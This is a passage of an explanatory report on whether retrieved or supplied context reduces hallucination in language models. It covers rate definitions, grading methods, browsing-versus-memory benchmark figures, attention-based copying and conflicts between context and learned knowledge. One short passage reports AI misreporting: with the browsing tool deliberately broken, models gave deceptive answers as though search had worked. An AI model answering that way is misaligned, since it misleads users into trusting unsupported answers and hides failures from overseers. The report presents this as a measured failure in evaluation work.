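# Does richer context reduce hallucination in language models, and how should that context be structured?

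## What are context and hallucination, and how is the effect of one on the other measured?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are usually fluent, but sometimes a model states a date, name or figure without any basis, in the same confident tone as everything else. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. A common remedy is to give the model relevant material along with the question, such as a company's manual, a patient's record or web search results, in the hope that it will use the material and invent less. Whether this works depends partly on what researchers count as a hallucination and what they divide the count by, and they don't agree on either.

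### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. A model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. It will write "raise" more often than not, and nothing in the procedure checks what the bank intends.

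Those probabilities depend on the context and on the model's parametric knowledge. Context is all the text a model receives with a request, including instructions, documents, data and the question. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training without seeing it in the context. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the interest-rate example, parametric knowledge might give "raise" a high probability because the bank was raising rates when people wrote the training text, but a recent press release in the context could move most of the probability to "hold".

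The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and any text that doesn't fit must be cut or divided. In *Sufficient Context*, a study of how models answer from retrieved documents, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one model with a small window to check their material, so they had to give it the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens.

The gaps in a model's parametric knowledge are fairly predictable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot work it out. Their analysis implies that after the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share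 of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A document in the context can help most with facts like these.

### Two errors with one name

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A model that answers "2001" when asked for the year is faithful but wrong, and the correct answer, 1998, would be unfaithful. The example also contains a knowledge conflict, which means that the context disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge.

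Both kinds of error are called hallucination, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happened. The word first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning spread to statements that contradict the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers in summarisation might call this reply a hallucination, but those in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify what it treats as true, how much of that the model could see, and which source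 takes precedence when two disagree.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines hallucination narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the context. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction helps people who build models, but it is less useful to the person who asked, who gets a wrong answer either way. A broader definition covers both errors by counting as a hallucination any specific statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the source the model was supposed to use.

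The term "extrinsic hallucination" can mean different things in different papers. In the older usage, which Alansari and Luqman (2025) follow in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. Bang and colleagues instead define extrinsic hallucination relative to the training data.

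The difference between truth and faithfulness matters when measuring the effect of context. A supplied document can make an answer truer only to the extent that the document is true, and a model that closely follows a false document will still score perfectly on faithfulness.

### Getting material into the prompt

Often a person pastes the material in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. It usually works like this:

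1. The program splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred tokens long.
2. It indexes them. In one common method a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and searches for the passages whose numbers lie closest.
4. It inserts the best few into the prompt, next to the question and the instructions.
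5. The language model answers from this enlarged context.

Joren and colleagues, for instance, retrieved five documents from Wikipedia for each question in HotpotQA, a standard question set. A search can miss the answer. When *KG-Guard* (2026) retrieved from a network of linked facts, the retrieved portion contained a correct answer for fewer than two-thirds of the questions. A search can also return a distractor, a text that resembles the needed evidence or shares its topic but does not contain the answer. Relevant context is therefore not always sufficient context, which has enough information to support a plausible, definite answer.

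Serialisation means turning a table, record or data series into a line of text that a model can read. Joren and colleagues converted the tables on web pages into Markdown, a simple plain-text format, and repeated the column headers whenever they split a large table.

A sparse input has few facts, few observations or missing values, so it lacks much of the information a user asks for.

### Three outcomes and two rates

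The basic experiment asks a model the same questions without supplied documents (closed-book) and with them (open-book). For each question, the model answers correctly (C), abstains (A) by declining to answer or saying that the information is missing, or hallucinates (H).

The share of correct answers doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, about the same as the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini at 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

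Researchers turn these counts into a hallucination rate in two main ways. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, divide hallucinations by all questions, H/(C+A+H). Bang and colleagues divide them by answered questions, H/(C+H). Added context can push these two rates in opposite directions, as an invented set of 100 questions shows:

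| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 20 | 60 |
| Abstained (A) | 60 | 10 |
| Hallucinated (H) | 20 | 30 |
| Hallucinations per question asked, H/(C+A+H) | 20% | 30% |
| Hallucinations per question answered, H/(C+H) | 50% | 33% |

With the documents, the model attempts 50 questions that it had left unanswered. Correct answers rise by 40 and hallucinations by 10. Two valid measures then give opposite results. A hospital that counts false statements per hundred queries would find that the context made things worse, while a user who wants to know how far to trust the answers the model does give would find them much more reliable.

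Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, abstained on every question in FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time, when it had no documents. Its hallucination rate without documents was therefore zero, so even one wrong answer with them would raise its rate per question asked. They also tested a small model, Mistral 7B, on Musique, whose questions each require several linked facts. Without passages, it answered 6.6% correctly, abstained on 29.8% and hallucinated on 63.6%. With passages, the figures were 28.8%, 11.8% and 59.4%. Hallucination fell only slightly per question asked, from 64% to 59%, but much more per question answered, from 91% to 67%.

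The rate per answered question can also mislead, because it leaves out refusals. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, hallucinated in 48% and 45% of the answers they gave, but the Llama model refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. For every 100 questions asked, the Llama model therefore gave about 8 hallucinated answers and 9 correct ones, while GPT-4o gave about 43 and 53. The rates with and without context also cover different sets of questions. In the invented example, the model answered 40 questions without context and 90 with it, and the extra 50 may well be harder.

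A model's willingness to answer affects these figures even when no context is added. When Zhao and colleagues let models reason for longer before answering from memory, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations on SimpleQA came on questions it had previously declined. Anthropic describes a similar shift between two of its 2026 models. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. An experiment on context therefore has to distinguish whether results changed because the model learned something from the documents or only because it became more or less willing to answer.

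A third formula goes by the same name. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get fully right. Its reported "hallucination rate" of 81% for GPT-5, which answered 39% correctly, therefore means about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants with a memory, uses nearly the same formula. In the invented example, the *AA-Omniscience* formula gives 25% without context and 75% with it. So a claim that some method "halves hallucination" means very little unless the reader knows the denominator. When a paper prints all three counts, readers can calculate each rate themselves.

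Jackson and colleagues also report a net score, which is the number of points left after adding one for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, with abstentions counting as zero. In the invented example, the net score rises from 0 to 30. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, and that this is one reason models keep guessing.

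A reply that abstains can still contain false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, where declining is the right response. It examined 64 replies that declined and found false or invented information about related things in 17% of them.

### How researchers score the answers

The simplest method is exact match, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer, character by character. A looser version accepts any reply that contains the reference. Both take little compute and give the same result every time, but both make obvious mistakes. Joren and colleagues show the looser version rejecting "August 13, 1896" because the reference read "13 August 1896", and "Jerry Buss" because the reference read "Gerald Hatten Buss". It also accepted a wrong reply about Amazon's most watched premiere because the reply contained the words "Rings of Power".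 For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Musique questions with sufficient context, this kind of matching marked 49% of answers correct, while a more flexible grader marked 74% correct. That 25-point gap is wider than the 22 points that the supplied passages added to Mistral's score on the same question set. String matching also cannot distinguish an abstention from a hallucination, since neither contains the reference.

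Longer answers mix true and false statements, so researchers check them claim by claim. Bang and colleagues use a model to split each sentence into separate claims. For example, a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag is split into the claims that it features a chrysanthemum, has a white background and is square. A program then divides Wikipedia pages into 256-token passages and finds the five closest to each claim, and a model decides whether they support it. The score includes the share of supported claims and a penalty for very short answers, because a model could otherwise do well by saying almost nothing. Checking claims against the supplied document measures faithfulness, whereas checking them against an outside reference such as Wikipedia comes closer to measuring truth.

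The third method, now very common, is to give a second model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and have it grade the reply. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) offer three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. "Not attempted" includes replies too vague to make a factual claim. Grading instructions also have to cover many details, such as how close a number must be. The SimpleQA instructions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), accept "115k" and "124k" as versions of the same figure but reject "113k".

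Judges agree with people fairly well on short answers. Zhao and colleagues compared 300 of their judge's grades with human ones and found two disagreements. Bang and colleagues measured 96.7% accuracy in recognising abstentions and 95.6% in grading correctness. But small error rates matter when hallucinations are rare. If 2 of 90 answers are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time will flag about 6 as wrong, and most of those will be correct.

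Judges' verdicts differ more on harder material, aside from any bias the judges may have. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a method that rewrites unsupported claims in a model's answers, and used three models to judge the results. The share of answers labelled as hallucinated fell by 28 percentage points with a Qwen model as judge, 21 with a Llama model and 1.5 with a Gemma model. The share fell with all three, but the size of the drop depended heavily on which judge was used.

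## Does giving a model the facts it needs make its answers more accurate?

Giving a model the facts it needs usually makes its answers more accurate, sometimes by a lot. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which a model answers the same prompts twice, once from memory and once with access to outside text. In a test OpenAI published in August 2025, its o3 model got 24% of its claims wrong when writing biographies from memory and about 6% wrong when it could search the web. Web search helped o3 much less on broader topics. The benefit depends heavily on how often the model errs without help, which varies with the subject and the model.

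### The same prompts with browsing off and on

The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing report released with the model, uses three sets of prompts. LongFact-Concepts has prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts, LongFact-Objects for answers about specific things such as people or places, and FActScore for biographies of notable people. A grading model checks the claims in each answer against the web, ten at a time, and the error rate is the share of claims it finds wrong.

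The table shows the rates OpenAI charted, with browsing off and on, for gpt-5-thinking (the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers) and its predecessor, o3.

| Model and prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 36% |
| gpt-5-thinking, LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6 | 43% |
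| gpt-5-thinking, FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| o3, LongFact-Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 | 24% |
| o3, LongFact-Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 2.8 | 35% |
| o3, FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 18.5 | 76% |

Both models gained most on biographies. This fits the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, since biographies contain many details that few training documents repeat. Broad concepts are easier because thousands of texts explain them in much the same way.

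Browsing made o3's error rate nearly the same across subjects. From memory, the rate ranged from 5.9% on concepts to 24.2% on biographies, but with browsing it was between 4.5% and 5.7% on all three sets. The remaining errors probably don't come from a lack of recall. The search may have missed the right page, the model may have misread it, or the grader may have been wrong.

Browsing also narrowed the gap between models. Error rates on FActScore ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% for the seven models in OpenAI's chart without browsing, and from 1.0% to 5.7% for the five that OpenAI tested with it. Some of this narrowing is arithmetic, because a model that gets 4 claims in 100 wrong can improve by at most 4 points. Browsing reduced the error rates of gpt-5-thinking and o3 by similar proportions, 73% and 76%, but the reductions in points were 2.7 and 18.5.

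Knowing less seems to be only a small part of why o3 had more to gain than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI found that, without the web, o3 answered 54% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking answered 55%. Yet o3 made more than six times as many errors per claim in biographies. I think this is because o3 wrote down more things it did not know.

A separate closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 and o3 gave nearly equal numbers of correct answers, but GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and o3 declined 2%. A model can have a lot to gain from context because its recall is poor, because it guesses freely, or both.

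The grader for these figures was o3, itself one of the models tested, and it checked claims against the web. If a browsing model and the grader both rely on the same wrong page, the error isn't counted. Errors are less likely to be missed this way when a model answers from memory, so the test may slightly overstate how much browsing improves accuracy. OpenAI used a similar grader on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and human checkers agreed with 75% of its verdicts on individual claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and thought the grader was right more often than the people. Even so, a fall from 1.1% to 0.7% is too small to rely on, but a fall from 24.2% to 5.7% is hard to explain by grading noise.

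### Newer models

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, shows a similar pattern. According to a Mashable article, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), the model's average hallucination rate was 10.9%, and web access cut it by 47%, to 5.8%. The same article gives rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for GPT-5.1. Web access therefore lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 5.1 points, nearly as much as the 5.9-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The article does not specify whether these rates are shares of claims or of responses, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

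eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than earlier models when using the web and 19.7% less without it, in tests that included medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with the web and 9.6% without it. Because these figures compare the model with earlier ones, they don't show how much web access itself reduces hallucinations.

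The new model made fewer errors from memory, but its errors with web access fell even more, so browsing removed a larger share of errors than it did in the old models. On the first set, the ratio of the error rate with the web to the rate without it changed by a factor of (1 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.197), or about 0.91. On the flagged conversations, the factor was about 0.86. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* attributes the better web answers to a better balance between what the model finds online and what it already knows.

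Since then, direct comparisons have become scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both test models on conversations that users had flagged, and report that each new model makes fewer errors than the one before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, on which the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. None of the three separates results with browsing from results without it. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes three factual tests, all without web search.

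The newest models clearly make fewer factual errors than those of 2025, but it is less clear how much of the remaining error outside text would remove. If the models make fewer errors when answering from memory, outside text can remove fewer percentage points of error, but the GPT-5.3 figures are a reason not to assume that the relative reduction has shrunk.

### Recall, search and reading a supplied document

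Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested 15 models from 2025 on recall, web search and grounding, which here means keeping to a supplied document. The recall set has 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The team kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer from memory. The search set has 1,884 questions, such as what was the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and most of them need several linked facts. Every model used the same search engine, and the software added the results to the model's context.

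The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's scores on them does not measure the effect of search. But the way the team built the search set allows two comparisons on the same questions.

The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so its score from memory on the remaining questions was zero by construction. With search, it answered 60% correctly, abstained on 21.5% and got about 18.5% wrong. This somewhat overstates the benefit of search, since a model that fails a question once may get it right on a second attempt without search. The results still show that search can supply more than half of the facts that a model could not produce alone, though a good number of errors remain.

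Search helped much less in the other comparison. The team made 932 of the questions by replacing the name in a simple question with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". A model has to work out whom such a question is about before it can search for the answer. In an early check, the Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it, although later models do far better on the full set.

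The next table gives results for six of the models. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Recall: correct | Recall: abstained | Recall: wrong | Search: correct | Search: abstained | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
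| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both answered about 16% of questions correctly from memory and about 67% with search. From memory, GPT-5 mini mostly abstained, while Grok 4 Fast mostly answered wrongly. Allowing for the different questions, search seems to have replaced GPT-5 mini's abstentions and Grok 4 Fast's errors with correct answers. The share of questions answered wrongly fell by about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 58 for Grok 4 Fast. Adding search to a cautious model should therefore make it more useful but only slightly less prone to error.

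As in OpenAI's charts, the gap between models narrows here. Across all 15 models, recall scores ranged from 15.7% to 76.4%, while search scores ranged only from 60.0% to 83.8%. A small, cheap model with search can answer more questions correctly than many large models do from memory.

The grounding test removes the search step. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and told the model to use only the document. The requests called for long answers but not for mathematics or expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and o3 at 36.2%. So even when given the document, the best of these models produced an unacceptable answer about a quarter of the time. This failure rate makes the models look worse than they are, because the judges assess each answer as a whole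 and a long answer leaves more room for mistakes. The score also measures whether an answer is faithful to the document, which doesn't establish that it is true.

Models that did well on search did not always do well on grounding, so a search score is of little help in choosing a model to summarise contracts. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both recall and search but scored about 5 points below its predecessor on grounding. o3 answered about 75% of the search questions correctly but had the second-lowest grounding score of all 15 models.

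### Law, medicine and finance

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have a strong reason to prevent hallucination, since an invented court case can get a lawyer into serious trouble. They also have large, well-kept collections of legal texts to retrieve from. Magesh and colleagues (2025), at Stanford, tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, which answered without such a collection.

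The comparison supports retrieval but doesn't isolate its effect, because the tools also differ from GPT-4 in their instructions and perhaps in their underlying models. The researchers also counted an answer as hallucinated if it cited a real source that did not support the statement. This is stricter than checking whether the statement is true, but sensible for lawyers, who rely on citations. These systems date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more lasting finding is that using a professional collection did not come close to eliminating errors, despite some of the marketing.

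Newer figures for specialised subjects are much lower, though they come from easier conditions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% on typical ChatGPT prompts in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions and financial and tax questions. This rate is almost certainly a share of claims, and the prompts came from ordinary users, while the Stanford team wrote many of its questions to be difficult.

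In August 2026, OpenAI tested models on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two updated models, made over 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI combines the results for the three professions and does not separate answers with and without browsing, so this is evidence of better models but little evidence of how much a medical document improves accuracy.

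### What browsing does besides supplying text

A model that browses can choose its own queries, search again if the results don't answer the question, and look up statements it would otherwise make from memory. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Models that searched more were not necessarily more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast searched the most, at 4.7, and ranked in the middle.

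The browsing results therefore measure the combined effect of repeated searching and the text it finds. A developer who pastes one document into a prompt does no repeated searching, and should not expect o3's 76% reduction. The experiment by Joren and colleagues is closer to that case because it gave the model a fixed set of passages, which only slightly reduced the small Mistral model's hallucinations per question asked. Mistral 7B is old and weak, and the passages did not always contain the answer, so this reduction is probably near the low end of what a developer can expect.

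Each step of the procedure can also fail. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which six models with web search answered questions about BBC news reports in six languages. A wrong name in the question can lead the search to the wrong pages, a retrieved page may lack the fact needed, and a model may read a page poorly if its training included little text in the page's language.

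Sometimes a search returns nothing and the model answers as though it had worked. When OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. Later models have improved further. In a similar OpenAI test with the search tool unavailable, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the problem one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This failure is worse for a user than having no search, because the answer appears to rest on sources.

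Access to browsing doesn't guarantee accurate answers in ordinary use either. OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of o3's claims on typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing enabled, more than double o3's error rate on any of the three public sets with browsing. Real prompts may be harder to check or less suited to search, and a model with browsing enabled doesn't have to use it.

### Why there is no single percentage

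Much of the confusion comes from whether hallucination is measured by claims or by responses. For the same ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% for o3. The reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is therefore 65% when measured by claims and 78% when measured by responses.

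The reported error rates for GPT-5.2 vary even more. Besides the 10.9% and 5.8% above, and the rates below 1% in five fields, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that 6.2% of responses had at least one error, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1. That test used search and the maximum reasoning effort. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a low error rate per claim can produce a much higher error rate per response. If a response contains *n* claims and each has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With eight claims and an error rate of 1% per claim, about 8% of responses contain an error. OpenAI makes the same point in *Introducing GPT-5.2*.

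Using one unit throughout would not solve the problem, because the result also depends on the mix of questions. Averaged over the three question sets in the GPT-5 card, browsing reduces the error rate by 60% for both gpt-5-thinking and o3. Without the biographies, the reductions are 40% and 30%. The agreement between the two models therefore does not establish a general rule, since the 60% is largely due to biographies making up a third of the test, and a different share would have changed it.

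## How does a model use supplied text, and what if it conflicts with what the model learned?

A supplied fact can improve a model's answer only if the model uses it. Most current models draw on the prompt through attention, a mechanism that passes information between tokens. Attention copies false statements as readily as true ones, so a model may repeat an error in its context even when it could have answered correctly from its training. How often this happens depends heavily on the task and on how the prompt presents the material.

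### How attention copies text

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Attention consists of many heads working side by side. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far, all of them lists of numbers. It then compares the query with each key. If the query is *q*, the keys are *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, and each has *d* numbers, the weight on token *i* is

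exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

The weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, and the model adds the result to the current token's list. A token whose key closely matches the query therefore contributes more of its information, and no step checks whether its text is true.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a simple form of copying found in small models with two layers. Take the word "waxwing", an example from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. A model reads it as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word has already appeared and a new "w" comes up later, copying works like this:

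1. In the first layer, a head copies information from each token to the one after it, so "ax" now carries a record that "w" came before it.
2. In the second layer, another head, called an induction head, matches the new "w" with that record and puts most of its weight on "ax".
3. The head raises the probability that "ax" comes next.
4. Once the model has written "ax", the same steps make "wing" likely.

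*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process needs two layers because nothing connects "ax" with the new "w" at the start. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally.

Answering from a document takes more than this, because a question rarely repeats the exact words that come before the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in long, unrelated texts, asked models about it, and looked for attention heads that put their greatest weight on the token the model was about to copy. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the hidden sentence, and the team called them retrieval heads. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on long prompts, also reports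 that they usually make up less than 5% of heads.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model's score on a test of finding hidden sentences fell below 50%. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads switched off, a model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead, a fluent and plausible answer that the text did not contain. Scores hardly changed on tests in which the model answered straight away, presumably from memory.

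This method detects only word-for-word copying, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out, but models can also copy by meaning. Feucht and colleagues found separate heads that carry over the meaning of a whole word, which models rely on to translate or find synonyms. When the researchers disabled 32 of the word-for-word heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. It could no longer reliably copy random tokens, which have no meaning to carry over. Copying a reference number or part code probably also depends on the word-for-word heads.

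### Where copying meets recall

Language models use attention both to read supplied text and to recall learned facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, feed-forward networks add facts associated with Beats Music to the last token of its name. Attention then passes the relation, ownership, to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out "Apple" from the facts added to the name's last token.

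Now suppose the context states that Sony owns Beats Music. Some heads bring "Sony" to the last token while others bring "Apple", and the model's probabilities depend on both. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found that largely different heads serve these two functions in GPT-2 XL. The division may not be fixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, cite later work in which heads switched functions after a slight change in the degree of conflict. In their own tests, the model's preference between the two answers became clear only in the second half of its layers.

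The wording around a claim can determine whether a model follows the supplied text or what it learned in training. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false statements about the colours of familiar things. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90% of the time when grass was described as "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when the claim was described as an unverified rumour. The researchers then took the component of the model's internal numbers that tracks how authoritative a claim sounds and swapped it between the two kinds of prompt. By their measure, this alone reproduced 68% of the difference in the Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Personal confidence had almost no effect on Qwen, whose answers shifted by about one percentage point when "I might be wrong" was changed to "I am certain".

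### Models without attention

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested what attention contributes by comparing Pythia models, which use it, with Mamba models, which instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size and update it at every token. They used five pairs of models of similar size, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both models in each pair had learned from the same text, divided into the same tokens.

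On 200 obscure questions without context, the largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each answered 3 correctly, and both made factual errors on 182 of them. Mamba, which has no attention, thus failed at recall about as often as Pythia, although scores this low could hide a small difference. The result is compatible with Geva and colleagues' findings, because Mamba has its own way of moving information between tokens.

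The models differed much more when the context was false. The team took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version of each (Sydney) among unrelated true statements, in texts of 9 or 31 lines. Three positions and two lengths gave 666 prompts per model. The largest Pythia repeated the false statement in 650 of them and the largest Mamba in 566. The table covers the 31-line texts and leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the planted line.

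| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the false fact | Mamba repeated the false fact | Pythia, facts both models knew | Mamba, facts both models knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 92% | 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 94% | 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 97% | 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 95% | 75% |

The last two columns matter because Mamba models had generally learned more of the facts, and a model can keep its learned answer despite conflicting text only if it has learned one. The gap remains when the comparison is limited to facts that both models had learned.

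Sadi and colleagues conclude that Mamba weighs the text against what it already knows. I am less sure, because Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, and the results could also come from that summary losing detail as the text grows. The largest Mamba followed the false line in 94% of the short texts but only 76% of the long ones, and least often when the line was in the middle. Mamba could usually report a planted fact that it hadn't learned, but a faint trace of the fact may be enough when no learned answer competes with it. The prompts also included examples telling the models to answer only from the text, so Pythia was following instructions more faithfully. All these models are small and lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the percentages don't apply to current products.

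### When a model's own error becomes context

A model continues from its own earlier text, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Sadi and colleagues tested this with three assistant models, including GPT-OSS-120B. They collected 111 answers to obscure questions, each containing a wrong fact that the model had built further claims on. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

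Two further checks suggest that the first mistake did not stop the model from stating facts it knew. When the team replaced the error with a different wrong fact, 61% of the answers had no later errors, compared with 55% when they replaced it with the correct fact. That difference could easily be chance. When the team asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

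Some of the improvement may come from the team's choice of answers that already contained follow-on claims, since almost any fresh continuation might look better than those. Inserting one correct fact does not give a model the rest of what it needs to know about an obscure subject, and almost half of the corrected answers still went wrong.

### Writing sentences from false data

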